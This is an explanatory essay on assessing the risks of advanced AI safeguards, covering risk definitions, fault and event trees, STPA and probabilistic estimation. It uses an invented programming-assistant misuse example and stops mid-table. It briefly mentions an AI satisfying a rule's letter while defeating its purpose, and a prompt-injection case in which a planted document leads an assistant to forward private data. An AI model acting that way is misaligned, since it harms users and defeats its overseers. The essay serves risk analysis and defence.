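# Whether Reactive and Probabilistic Safeguards Can Give Adequate Assurance Against Advanced AI Risks

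## What adequate assurance means and who disagrees about it

Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as large language models and the software agents that run on them, protect the public mainly with safeguards that work most of the time. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (smaller programs that scan requests and answers for forbidden content), and monitor use so that staff can step in when something goes wrong. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence that others can check, that a system with these safeguards meets a stated safety claim.

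An assessor, who may be a regulator, an outside auditor or a committee inside the company, has to judge whether a developer has earned that confidence. Suppose a developer reports that its safeguards block 99% of requests for help in making a dangerous pathogen, and considers this sufficient. Even if the figure is accurate, the assessor does not know which requests the developer tried, how many real ones to expect, or what could follow from the 1% that get through.

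### Risk, hazard and safeguard

Engineers met this problem long before AI. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, split the question "what is the risk?" into three:

- What can happen?
- How likely is it?
- If it does happen, what are the consequences?

An answer to the first question is a scenario, meaning a causal sequence of steps from a source of danger to a harm. If each scenario *s* has a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

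R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick rejected the common shorthand that risk is probability times consequence. A scenario with a 1 in 10 chance each year of killing one person and a scenario with a 1 in 10 million chance each year of killing a million people both give 0.1 expected deaths a year, yet few people would treat them alike. Recording each scenario, its probability and its consequence as a separate triplet preserves the difference. It also lets an analyst draw a risk curve, which shows the total probability of all scenarios that do at least a given level of damage.

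A hazard is a source of danger. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is a hazard to anyone who wants to cross it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in a liner such as the Queen Elizabeth. The liner is a safeguard, a measure that makes a harmful scenario less likely or less severe. A model's skill at writing malicious software is likewise a hazard. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, stress the difference between hazard and risk because most published attempts to estimate AI risk stop at measuring what models are capable of. A capability score is an input to a risk estimate, but it does not show who would use the capability, against whom, or with what result.

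Kaplan and Garrick held that adding safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the assessor has accounted for all the safeguards.

Part of that remainder comes from scenarios that nobody has thought of. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American analysis of nuclear accidents, objected that the list of possible accidents is infinite while any analysis is finite. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this and proposed an extra category, "other", to which the analyst must also assign a probability. The analyst always has as evidence the fact that no scenario in this category has happened yet, which carries some weight for a reactor design with decades of operation but very little for an AI model released last month. Kaplan and Garrick also pointed out that the alternatives to building a reactor have unlisted scenarios of their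 own, so an incomplete list cannot by itself settle whether to build one.

### Two distinctions that people run together

Critics often call AI safeguards both "reactive" and "probabilistic", but the two words describe different properties. "Reactive" refers to timing, since a reactive safeguard acts after a harmful attempt or failure has begun, while a preventive one acts before. "Probabilistic" refers to how strong a claim one can make for the safeguard. A probabilistic safeguard stops some fraction of harmful events, so its failure rate measures how well it works. Deterministic assurance means showing that a property holds in every case covered by stated assumptions, regardless of how likely each case is.

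All four combinations exist:

| | Probabilistic | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| **Preventive** | A trained refusal: the model declines most dangerous requests, but some wordings get past it | A read-only account: the operating system rejects every attempt by an AI agent to delete a file |
| **Reactive** | Monitoring: reviewers find some of the misuse in the logs and close the accounts | A circuit breaker: it cuts the current whenever the current exceeds a set limit |

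The entries on the right depend on assumptions. The read-only account protects the files if the operating system enforces permissions correctly and nobody gives the agent a second account. The breaker protects the wiring if it works and has the right rating. Where these assumptions don't hold, the demonstration supports no conclusion.

Whether a safeguard is preventive or reactive depends on which event it is judged against. A refusal counts as preventive here because the harmful event in the scenario is the dangerous answer, which the model never produces. One could also argue that it is reactive, since it comes after the attacker's request. An assessor should therefore settle on the event before classifying safeguards.

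A safeguard can be too slow or too unreliable, and fixing one problem does not fix the other. A circuit breaker acts only after a fault has begun, but it still protects reliably because a wire takes time to overheat. An AI model can refuse a request before any harm occurs, but there is no protection when the model fails to refuse. If a company makes its monitoring instantaneous without making it better at detecting misuse, the monitoring will miss the same share of misuse as before.

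Many AI safeguards are heuristic, meaning that developers adopt them because they seem to help, without an established failure rate or proof. These safeguards do not yet belong in either column of the table. A trained refusal, for example, becomes a probabilistic safeguard in the useful sense only once someone has measured how often it fails and under what conditions.

"Deterministic" has a narrower meaning in some industries. In the deterministic safety analysis that Touzet and colleagues describe, engineers take a limited list of severe accidents, make pessimistic assumptions about each, and check whether the design stays within fixed limits, which gives a pass or a fail. In probabilistic analysis, engineers instead try to cover every credible accident and produce a risk profile, which a regulator can compare with a set tolerance. A pass in deterministic analysis covers only the accidents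 on the list, so it assumes the list is complete.

A safety guarantee can also combine proof and probability. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) allows a guarantee to be either a proof that a system never violates its specification or a sound upper limit on the probability that it does. The second form is a rigorous claim about the failure rate, so a system can have a proven guarantee and still carry some risk.

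### When safeguards are adequate

The word "adequate" has no meaning until the developer and the assessor have stated a claim, a risk threshold and a level of confidence.

An assessor can check a safety claim only if it specifies the system, the setting, the harm and the people who might try to cause it, so "the model is safe" is too vague. In the pathogen example, the developer might claim that members of the public who use the model through the company's website will not obtain a workable protocol from it over the coming year. The assessor can then estimate how many serious attempts to expect. If there are 10,000 and the 99% figure holds for them, 100 will succeed, a leak rate that might be tolerable for spam but intolerable for pathogens.

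A risk threshold is a level of risk, set in advance, above which a system may not be developed or deployed. It expresses how much harm a society is prepared to accept, so test results cannot supply it. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that society state its limit as a curve showing the tolerable yearly frequency of harmful events of each size, ideally chosen through collective deliberation. Touzet and colleagues also leave most of this choice to policymakers, but argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero.

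That last demand is hard to reconcile with Kaplan and Garrick's principle that risk is never zero. A deterministic demonstration can at most establish that the probability is zero under its assumptions, which may be false. A rule requiring zero risk is therefore best read as specifying the kind of evidence a developer must provide.

The level of confidence in a failure rate differs from the rate itself, though a single percentage can easily hide the difference. Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials and "probability" for a measure of someone's state of knowledge. If one developer sees 2 failures in 2,000 trials and another sees 1,000 in a million, both would report a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but the second has much stronger evidence for it. A complete statement gives both the rate and the confidence level, for example 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in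 500 attempts of a specified kind will succeed.

Kaplan and Garrick thought that when data are scarce, there is nothing to use but probability in their sense. This is reasonable, but it only gives the assessor a way to write down a belief, and that belief is still only as good as the evidence for it. Touzet and colleagues favour putting numbers on AI risk, but they warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise.

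Dalrymple and colleagues place the burden of producing evidence on developers once a system passes some level of risk or capability. The developer must then show positive grounds for confidence, so it is not enough for an assessor to find no sign of danger. If assessors instead had to show that the system was dangerous, a lack of evidence would count in the developer's favour.

### Why advanced AI is hard to assess

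*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI systems with power grids. An engineer assessing a grid can draw its generators, lines and breakers, look up how often each one fails, and combine the rates. A neural network has no separate components with known failure rates. Developers train it by adjusting an enormous number of internal values until the outputs fit the data, rather than specifying its behaviour part by part, and nobody has a blueprint that explains why a given input leads to a given output.

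A model's uses are also open-ended, since the same model may draft contracts and operate a laboratory's ordering system. A nuclear regulator can agree on a list of the worst credible accidents for a plant, but Touzet and colleagues argue that such a list for a general-purpose system would soon be incomplete, because the system's range of behaviour is so wide and new abilities appear so unpredictably.

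Attackers, unlike physical hazards such as metal fatigue, can also learn from the safeguards they face. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an attacker who uses 100 failed attempts to design the next one, to show why treating attacks as independent trials understates the chance of an eventual breach. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail over several months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. The AI system itself may add to the difficulty, because training can produce behaviour that satisfies the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose.

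Engineers working on older technologies could also learn from a long and often deadly record of failures. According to figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. AI has little comparable history. Nobody can directly test some of the gravest scenarios, such as a permanent loss of human control over a system, and waiting for a record to build up would defeat the purpose of the assessment.

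### The main positions

Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment want to adapt probabilistic risk assessment, the method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to trace accident sequences and estimate the likelihood and severity of each. They propose using broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities, and recording every assumption.

A second group wants to require provable safety. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only path to guaranteed control, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a quantitative guarantee that a verifier checks against a mathematical model of the world and a specification of acceptable effects.

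Touzet and colleagues, most of them at the organisation SaferAI, want to combine the two approaches, with deterministic guarantees against the worst harms and probabilistic assessment of the rest. They found this combination in all five industries they reviewed, including nuclear power, aviation and finance. They concede that current AI systems cannot provide such guarantees and call for research to make them possible.

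The sceptics doubt that proofs will cover the risks that matter. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that the physical world is too complex to capture in such a system. Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that a proof about a model of the world does not show that the model is accurate.

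These camps are closer on the value of proof than their papers' titles suggest. Wisakanto and colleagues write that the most dependable assurances about advanced AI will be provable, and offer their method for cases where no proof exists. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, would keep formal verification as one of several methods. On the other side, Omohundro describes a narrower goal than proving that an AI system will always behave well. In an online reply to Dickson, he says he aims to secure computers, cryptography and other infrastructure against AI attacks by designing them from the start so that people can verify them.

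People currently disagree about which claims anyone can prove in time, and what an assessor should accept until then. Dickson thinks it is reasonable to ask formal models for rough estimates of failure rates, but finds an estimate that a DNA synthesiser will make a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time much less interesting than a guarantee that it never will. Tegmark says in his talk *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence without safety bounds, "quantitative safety bounds at least", should be illegal, and compares this rule with the one for selling medicines. Drug regulators rely on clinical trials, which yield failure rates with stated confidence, so a probabilistic safeguard with good enough evidence could in principle meet the weaker standard of quantitative bounds.

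## Building risk scenarios for an advanced AI system

A failure rate or a proof helps an assessor only once it is clear which harmful events a safeguard has to stop. The assessor therefore starts by writing scenarios. According to Touzet and colleagues, a well-formed scenario names:

- the hazard or threat that starts it;
- the conditions that must already hold;
- the events in between, including human actions, in causal order;
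- the points where safeguards may succeed or fail;
- the final harm.

The assessor builds scenarios by defining the system's boundary, listing its hazards, tracing paths from hazards to harms, marking where safeguards act, and choosing which scenarios to keep.

### Setting the boundary

The system under assessment includes the model, the tools it can use, the permissions it holds and the people who can reach it. For example, if an AI assistant for programmers can only display text, a person has to carry out any harmful step. If a company gives the same model a tool for running programs and an account on its servers, the assistant can delete files without anyone's help. If the company then opens the service to the public, it will have users whose motives it cannot check.

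Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to record the system's design, setting, intended uses and existing safeguards, and the period the assessment covers. For the assistant, the record might specify one version of the model, permission to run programs in a closed test environment, access for anyone with a paid account, and a one-year period. A new tool or a new group of users would then be reason to reopen the assessment.

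The record should also state what lies outside the boundary. The project page for the same framework, *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, warns that many AI safety measures depend on central control and could fail if someone gained unauthorised access to the model's weights, the numerical values that determine its behaviour. An assessor may leave theft of the weights out of the analysis, but readers need to be told.

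### Listing hazards

Assessors tend to begin with the dangers they have heard most about. To counter this, Wisakanto and colleagues have them work through four categories:

- capabilities, meaning what the system can do, such as planning;
- domain knowledge, such as expertise in biology or software flaws;
- affordances, meaning the inputs, settings and surroundings through which the system acts, such as internet access;
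- impact domains, meaning the individuals, social institutions or parts of the natural world that could suffer.

Each category divides into groups, then single aspects, then clusters of hazards, and finally individual hazards. The entries at the two lowest levels are only examples, and assessors have to add hazards that fit their own system. One suggested source is MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that hackers use. After reading its entry on phishing, an assessor could add a hazard in which an AI system writes a deceptive message tailored to each victim.

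The assessor then applies what Wisakanto and colleagues call bottleneck analysis to each aspect, imagining it at the highest level plausible for the system while holding everything else fixed. The purpose is to find thresholds where a gradual improvement makes a new type of harm possible. For example, the assessor might suppose that the programming assistant's planning improved as far as it plausibly could, with the same tools and permissions, and ask at what point it could sustain a long deception. The exercise also works for impact domains. If the public became much worse at checking facts, an AI system no more capable than existing ones might mislead people on a far larger scale.

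A system can cause harm by failing at something people want or by succeeding at something they don't want. Standard tests of accuracy and robustness find many of the failures. Harmful successes are harder to look for because the system may be meeting its specification. Wisakanto and colleagues expect these successes to do more damage than failures. The two can also combine, for example when an agent that plans well misunderstands a safety instruction and carries out an unsafe plan efficiently.

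Aspects that are harmless alone can also be dangerous together. Strong reasoning, knowledge of software flaws and privileged access to a network might together allow an attack that no two of them would. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 aspects form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues provide a grid for working through the pairs, but for larger groups they rely on threats people already know of or can imagine.

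Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorts risks by how they unfold instead of by the parts of the system. The paper covers six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. Chin describes each along seven dimensions. Two of the six compare as follows:

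| Dimension | Question | Cyber offence | Geopolitical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does someone mean to cause harm? | Intentional | Unintentional |
| Competency | Does the AI cause harm by succeeding or by failing? | Succeeding | Variable |
| Entity | Do humans act, or AI systems, or both? | Variable | Variable |
| Polarity | Does one agent cause the harm, or do several interact? | One agent | Variable |
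| Linearity | Is there a direct chain of causes, or are there feedback loops? | Direct chain | Feedback loops |
| Reach | Does the harm stay with those involved or spill over to others? | Stays | Spills over |
| Order | Is the harm a direct effect or a reaction to one? | Direct | Reaction |

The answers suggest types of safeguard. For intentional harm, Chin's list includes customer identity checks and detection of malicious use. For unintentional harm, it includes clearer accountability and investigation of the causes of incidents.

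Some of the classifications are debatable. Chin classifies cyber offence as mostly affecting those directly involved, but also lists damage to critical infrastructure as a possible consequence, which would hurt many people who had no part in the attack. Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective. They are most useful for noticing gaps. If every scenario on an assessor's list involves a single attacker and a direct chain of causes, the assessor has probably overlooked harms that build up through many systems.

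### Tracing paths to harm

To build a fault tree, an analyst writes a harm at the top, works out what would have to happen for it to occur, and repeats this for each cause until the causes are simple enough to examine. The analyst joins causes with an AND gate if they must all occur, and with an OR gate if any one is enough.

Suppose the harm is a serious cyberattack that succeeds with the invented assistant's help. The basic events might be:

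- A: someone attempts to misuse the model;
- R: the model fails to refuse;
- C: the classifier misses the dangerous answer;
- M: account monitoring does not stop the user in time;
- W: the attacker has a stolen copy of the model and has removed its safeguards;
- V: the target's own defences fail.

The tree then comes down to one formula:

Harm = A AND V AND ((R AND C AND M) OR W)

A minimal cut set is a combination of events that is just enough to cause the harm, so that removing any one event prevents it. This tree has two minimal cut sets, {A, V, R, C, M} and {A, V, W}. Since {A, V, W} includes no failure by the refusal, the classifier or the monitoring, a company could perfect all three and attackers with a stolen copy could still cause the harm. A shorter set isn't necessarily more likely, though, because stealing a model may be much harder than fooling a classifier.

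Analysts have to place the AND and OR gates in a fault tree carefully. Touzet and colleagues sketch a tree for an AI disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. It combines convincing fake media AND a failure of human reviewers to detect them OR targeted delivery to persuadable voters OR amplification by recommendation algorithms. Without brackets, this could mean that amplification alone is enough to destabilise the election. A more plausible reading requires the fakes, the failure to detect them, and either targeted delivery or amplification. The two readings have different minimal cut sets, so analysts would put safeguards in different places depending on which one they used.

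A fault tree is good at finding combinations of events that lead to a harm, but only if the analyst has already thought of that harm. Khlaaf (2023) also objects, in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, that fault trees and similar techniques come from hardware safety, where parts fail at random, for example from radiation damage. Software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause that remains until someone changes the design. Khlaaf argues that measuring random failures does little to uncover such a cause. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system may discover failure paths of its own.

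Khlaaf's objection is stronger against the numbers in a fault tree than against its logic. R, C and M must still occur together for that route to lead to harm, whether or not they occur at random. The point about new failure paths is harder to answer, because the tree includes only the paths that analysts have identified.

An event tree traces what could follow from an initial event, branching at each stage according to whether a safeguard works or a condition holds. The invented example below starts with 100 attempts a year to misuse the assistant for a serious cyberattack.

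```
100 attempts a year
├─ the model refuses ......................... 1. no help
└─ the model answers
   ├─ the classifier blocks the answer ....... 2. no help
   └─ the classifier lets the answer through
      ├─ staff spot the misuse and close
      │  the account in time ................. 3. attempt stopped
      └─ staff miss it or act too late
         ├─ the attack fails in the
         │  real world ....................... 4. no serious harm
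         └─ the attack succeeds .............. 5. serious harm
```

Each attempt ends in exactly one of the five outcomes, so the yearly totals must add up to 100. To forecast how many attempts end in serious harm, the assessor would need the probability of each branch given what happened earlier on the path. For example, the classifier receives only answers to requests that got past the refusal, and these may be unusually well disguised.

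The assessor also has to define an attempt. If each message counted as one, the refusal stage would have a success rate of 39 out of 40 against a person who sent 40 versions of a request and got past it with the last. This example therefore counts everything a person or group does against one target as a single attempt.

An event tree covers only what follows from its first event. Because this one begins with misuse of the company's service, it leaves out attacks with a stolen copy and damage that an agent does by mistake. Some harms have no obvious first event. Chin finds no single trigger for environmental harm from data centres, because it accumulates continuously. Chin also notes that once an AI race has raised tensions between states, almost any incident could set off a conflict.

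Analysts often use the two trees together, with an event tree for the sequence and a fault tree for how each safeguard in it could fail. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, suspect that the trees are too simple on their own to give much insight into catastrophic AI risk, which depends on economic and political factors as well as component failures.

Wisakanto and colleagues try to include those factors by following each path from the system into society. Each pathway starts with an aspect of the system and a hazard close to it, passes through intermediate steps, and ends with a final hazard and the people or institutions harmed. In one of their examples, an assistant adds outside documents to the store of information it consults. Someone plants a document containing hidden instructions, and the assistant later retrieves it during routine work and forwards private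 data to an outsider.

The pathways also include the mechanisms that carry or amplify a harm between steps. If a diagnostic tool has a slight bias, the harm in one clinic may be small, but it accumulates over many patients and spreads when other hospitals adopt similar models. Assessors trace these pathways forward from the system and backward from the harm. A harm they identify only by working backward indicates a gap in the forward analysis.

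Chin's simpler pathways consist of a hazard, an event and a consequence. For cyber offence, the hazard is a model with offensive skills, the event is an attack, and one possible consequence is damage to critical infrastructure. Chin fills in the steps with a flowchart and identifies where someone could intervene, for instance by reducing the model's abilities beforehand or limiting the damage afterwards. Each flowchart follows one illustrative scenario and gives no probabilities or severities, so an assessor can use it as a first draft but would still have to look for other routes to harm.

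### Marking where safeguards act

In a bow-tie diagram, the analyst puts one critical event in the middle, with its causes on the left, as in a fault tree, and its consequences on the right, as in an event tree. Safeguards on the left are meant to prevent the event, and those on the right to limit the damage. For the programming assistant, the critical event might be that an attacker receives a usable answer. The refusal and the classifier would then go on the left, with account monitoring and the target's own defences on the right.

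A bow-tie diagram makes it easy to spot a cause that has no safeguard in its path, and Koessler and Schuett include the method partly because it is simple. But a safeguard looks the same in the diagram whether it stops 99% of attempts or 10%, and two safeguards can look separate even if the same trick defeats both. A diagram can also include safeguards that do not exist yet. Touzet and colleagues sketch a bow-tie for loss of control over an AI agent, with coordinated international shutdown protocols among the safeguards on the right. An assessor would have to find out whether any states have agreed to such protocols before counting them as a safeguard.

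System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for failures of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. The analyst maps who or what controls each process, what instructions they give and what feedback they receive. The next step is to identify when an instruction could be unsafe:

- nobody gives it when it is needed;
- someone gives it when it is dangerous;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
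- it stops too soon or continues too long.

The analyst then works out what could lead to each of these.

Touzet and colleagues apply this to the release of a language model. One controller is a program that checks the model's outputs against company policy, and another is a team that monitors the model after release. The unsafe action occurs when the program approves a disguised request for a laboratory protocol and the human override comes too late. An analyst looking for broken parts might miss this scenario, because the program may have applied its rules correctly and the team may have worked at its normal speed.

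Chin recommends STPA for harms that arise from feedback loops and interacting failures. STPA's main limitation for an assessor is that it produces no likelihoods, so it cannot show which unsafe actions matter most. It also depends on a complete map of controls. If the analyst forgets that an outsider can give an agent instructions through a document, the outsider will not appear on the map as a controller.

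### Choosing which scenarios to keep

A thorough search produces more scenarios than anyone has time to analyse. Wisakanto and colleagues let assessors roughly judge severity to decide which paths to develop first. Touzet and colleagues suggest starting with the minimal cut sets, because these are the most direct routes to failure. They also describe a study in which Rodriguez and colleagues look for the most critical steps, or bottlenecks, in cyberattacks and measure how much AI reduces the resources needed to carry them out.

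It makes sense to rank scenarios by bottleneck because AI help with the step that defeats most attackers could greatly increase the number who succeed, while help with a step most already find easy changes little. In the invented event tree, the assistant might get a beginner past the one step that had always stopped them but give a capable attacker nothing new. An assessor should therefore split the 100 attempts by skill if the assistant helps the groups to very different degrees.

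Ranking scenarios by likelihood alone is risky because assessors short of time or resources may underestimate rare catastrophes, as Touzet and colleagues warn. Assessors should also record which scenarios they left out and why, so that others can challenge those choices or reopen a scenario when the system changes.

### What the list leaves out

Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every way in which AI could cause harm. Omissions are easy to overlook when assessors calculate total expected harm by summing probability times harm over the listed scenarios, because a missing scenario adds zero, just as it would if it had been proved impossible. Kaplan and Garrick's category of "other" scenarios avoids this only if the analyst assigns it a realistic value.

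Changing how scenarios are combined does not solve the problem of missing scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues propose reporting the highest risk level among the scenarios instead of an average, so that milder scenarios don't dilute a severe one. But if the most severe scenario is missing, the summary gives the level of the next worst, and a reader can't tell that anything was left out.

The best defence of a structured search for hazards is that every other method also misses some. Developers often test for a fixed set of familiar dangers, and a structured search at least prompts them to consider capabilities, knowledge, affordances and impacts that they would otherwise skip. Wisakanto and colleagues accept less depth in exchange for this breadth because they think "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one. The search should help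 most with hazards that specialists already understand but a particular assessor has forgotten. It should help much less with hazards that nobody has imagined, and the framework's project page lists this limitation among the framework's weaknesses.

This reply is plausible, but the evidence for it is still thin. When Wisakanto and colleagues published their paper in 2025, the workbook for applying the method was an early version in its first user tests. Expert reviewers liked how the method breaks down complex scenarios, but Wisakanto and colleagues left studies of how many hazards it covers to future work. According to the project page, ready-made categories may also anchor assessors' thinking and discourage unusual ideas. A fair test would compare the hazards found by separate teams assessing the same system with and without the method.

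Khlaaf argues that evaluating a general-purpose model for every conceivable task is intractable, and that assessors should instead examine a whole system in a defined use. The paper dates from March 2023, when GPT-3 was a typical general-purpose model, although it appeared on a preprint server only in 2026. The idea comes from automated driving, where engineers specify an operational design domain, the conditions under which a vehicle should work properly. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. Aviation regulators likewise certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no standard assessment for a generic vehicle.

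Khlaaf defines an AI system's use by its application, the people involved, the points where harm can enter, the groups that discrimination law protects, and the assets at stake. Assessors work through combinations of these and record the hazards they find. One of Khlaaf's entries concerns a skin cancer classifier whose training data do not properly represent some groups, so it may miss cancers on non-white skin. An assessor looking at image classifiers in general could easily overlook this hazard, but it is much easier to see when the assessor specifies that the classifier is for medical diagnosis and includes patients as part of the system.

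A narrow definition can also hide risk. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that people who want a tractable safety argument may choose a convenient setting that is narrower than the one where the system will operate. Misuse is a particular difficulty because attackers don't follow the developer's stated purpose. If the company in the example says its assistant is only for routine programming, the 100 attempts a year will still happen unless the company also restricts who can use the assistant or what it can do.

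Khlaaf's approach therefore works best where the organisation controls how the system is used. A hospital that installs a general-purpose model knows its own patients, staff and equipment, so it can examine that use in detail. The model's developer cannot foresee every installation and still needs the broader search, partly to find dangers that the hospital could not discover by itself, such as theft of the model.

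## Estimating how likely and how harmful each scenario is

To turn the event tree for the programming assistant into a forecast, the assessor gives each branch a probability and multiplies along the path, as the engineers behind the Reactor Safety Study did. Suppose the assessor's best guesses for the 100 attempts a year are:

- the model fails to refuse 5% of them;
- the classifier misses 5% of the dangerous answers that follow;
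- staff miss 20% of the remaining misuse, or act too late;
- 1% of the attackers who get that far succeed.

The expected number of serious attacks is then:

100 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.0005 a year

That is one attack every 2,000 years. With no safeguards, all 100 attackers would get help and 1% of them would succeed, causing one attack a year. On these invented figures, the three safeguards together reduce the risk 2,000-fold.

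The result covers only misuse of the company's service. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone would steal the model and use it in a successful attack, theft would add twice as much risk as this misuse. The comparison also assumes that attackers who get past the safeguards are no more skilled than those who don't, but they probably are.

### Finding the numbers

An assessor can take numbers from incident records, capability tests and experts, then combine them using a Bayesian network and a Monte Carlo simulation.

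| Method | Input | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident data | Records of past attacks | How often attacks happen and succeed, and what they cost | Failed and undetected attacks are missing |
| Capability tests | Tasks for the AI model to attempt | A score | Reading the score as a risk |
| Structured expert elicitation | Evidence and precise questions for a panel | A best guess and a range from each expert | Overconfidence, or reliance on a shared starting figure |
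| Bayesian network | The probability of each event, given the events it depends on | The probability of the whole chain | A missing link between events |
| Monte Carlo simulation | A range for each quantity | A range for the result | Treating related quantities as independent |

Incident data are most useful for estimating the baseline, the risk before attackers get any real help from AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), a study led by SaferAI, bases its baselines on records from security companies, police forces, government agencies and the specialist press. These records have large gaps because attackers seldom publicise their failures and some victims keep quiet to protect their reputations. Criminals also change their methods, so figures that are two or three years old may describe a kind of attack that has become rare.

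Capability tests measure what an AI model can do on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A score affects a risk estimate only by changing the quantities that go into the estimate. Suppose two companies have models with identical scores on a hacking benchmark. One runs its model behind the three safeguards, and the other publishes its model's weights, so anyone can remove the safeguards. On the figures above, the first model leads to 0.0005 serious attacks a year and the second to 1.

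A higher capability score has no fixed effect on risk. It might mean that more people attempt attacks, that each attack is more likely to succeed, or that attackers can take on larger targets. It might also change very little if the capability it measures isn't a bottleneck for attackers. Many AI companies nevertheless add safeguards when a model's capability score passes a set level. Murray and colleagues object that a company cannot know how much these safeguards reduce the risk, or show that they are enough, without measuring the risk itself.

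Where there are neither records nor direct tests, the assessor has to ask experts. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing those of the others. The IDEA protocol, short for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate, is a structured version of this. Murray and colleagues used it as follows:

1. Each expert works alone and gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them.
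2. The experts meet to discuss their estimates and reasons, with an experienced forecaster leading the discussion.
3. Each expert gives a second, final set of estimates alone.
4. Analysts combine the final estimates.

Experts choose their own confidence level because there is evidence that this reduces overconfidence, though it does not eliminate it. An expert whose estimate is far from the rest of the group's should normally give a wide range, and Murray and colleagues checked whether their nine experts did so. The correlation between the width of an expert's range and the distance from the group average varied from 0.08, almost no relationship, to 0.8. Even if all nine experts agreed, they could still be wrong.

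### Combining the numbers

A Bayesian network is a diagram of events with arrows from each event to those that depend on it, and a table of probabilities for every event. It corrects a mistake that is easy to make in the calculation above. Suppose the company tested the refusal and the classifier separately, on the same mix of 90 beginners and 10 skilled attackers. Beginners get past either safeguard 1% of the time and skilled attackers 41% of the time, so each test gives an average failure rate of 5%. The chance of getting past both is:

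0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 × 0.41 = 0.0169

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.0025, which is too low because 82% of the attackers who get past the refusal are skilled, so the classifier misses 34% of the answers that reach it instead of 5%. With the other figures unchanged, the expected number of serious attacks rises from 0.0005 to about 0.0034 a year. The analyst represents this dependence on skill in the network with an arrow from the attacker's skill to each safeguard.

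*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, lists two advantages of Bayesian networks: they make the assumed causes explicit, and analysts can update them with new test results or incidents. Their main weakness is that they can need a very large number of probabilities. An event that depends on 10 others, each of which either happens or doesn't, needs 1,024. The paper adds that well-calibrated estimates are hard to get from experts, and a network can't correct poor ones.

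So far each quantity has had a single value. If the classifier's miss rate could instead be anywhere from 1% to 30%, and everything else keeps its original value, the estimate ranges from 0.0001 to 0.003 serious attacks a year, or one every 10,000 years to one every 330 years.

Several quantities are usually uncertain, and they are unlikely to all take their worst values together. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a value for each quantity from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose that each of the four probabilities in the example is 90% likely to be within a factor of three of the best guess, with errors in either direction equally likely. If the four errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is a 90% chance that the result is between 0.00006 and 0.0045 attacks a year, which is within a factor of nine of the figure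 calculated from the best guesses. The average is about 0.0012, more than twice that figure, because a few very high results pull it up.

The range is wider if the errors are related. An expert who is too optimistic about the refusal may be too optimistic about everything else, and four errors in the same direction would raise the factor from nine to 81. Murray and colleagues allow for this by picking one expert at random in each run and using only that person's estimates.

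Estimating harm raises a similar problem, because a few extreme events can account for most of the damage. Suppose that 99 in 100 serious attacks cost $1 million and the other costs $1 billion. The average is about $11 million, and the rare attack accounts for over 90% of it. An analyst with records of 20 attacks would have an 82% chance of having seen only $1 million attacks, and in that case would estimate the average at $1 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts' estimates of average harm probably don't account well for such extremes. They suggest modelling extreme losses separately and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed a given amount.

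Murray and colleagues measure all harm in US dollars, which makes different attacks comparable but leaves out deaths, injuries and distress. An attack on a hospital could therefore receive a low harm score because the hospital's computers were cheap to replace.

### What a single number hides

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, an engineer who specialises in risk analysis, distinguished six levels at which an analyst can treat uncertainty, in *Uncertainties in Risk Analysis* (1996). Applied to the programming assistant, they might look like this:

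| Level | What the analyst provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hazard | The assistant could help with a serious cyberattack |
| 1 | The worst case | All 100 attempts succeed |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | 0.04 attacks a year, with all four probabilities at three times the best guess |
| 3 | A best estimate | 0.0005 attacks a year |
| 4 | One risk curve | The probability of each level of damage, with all the uncertainty combined |
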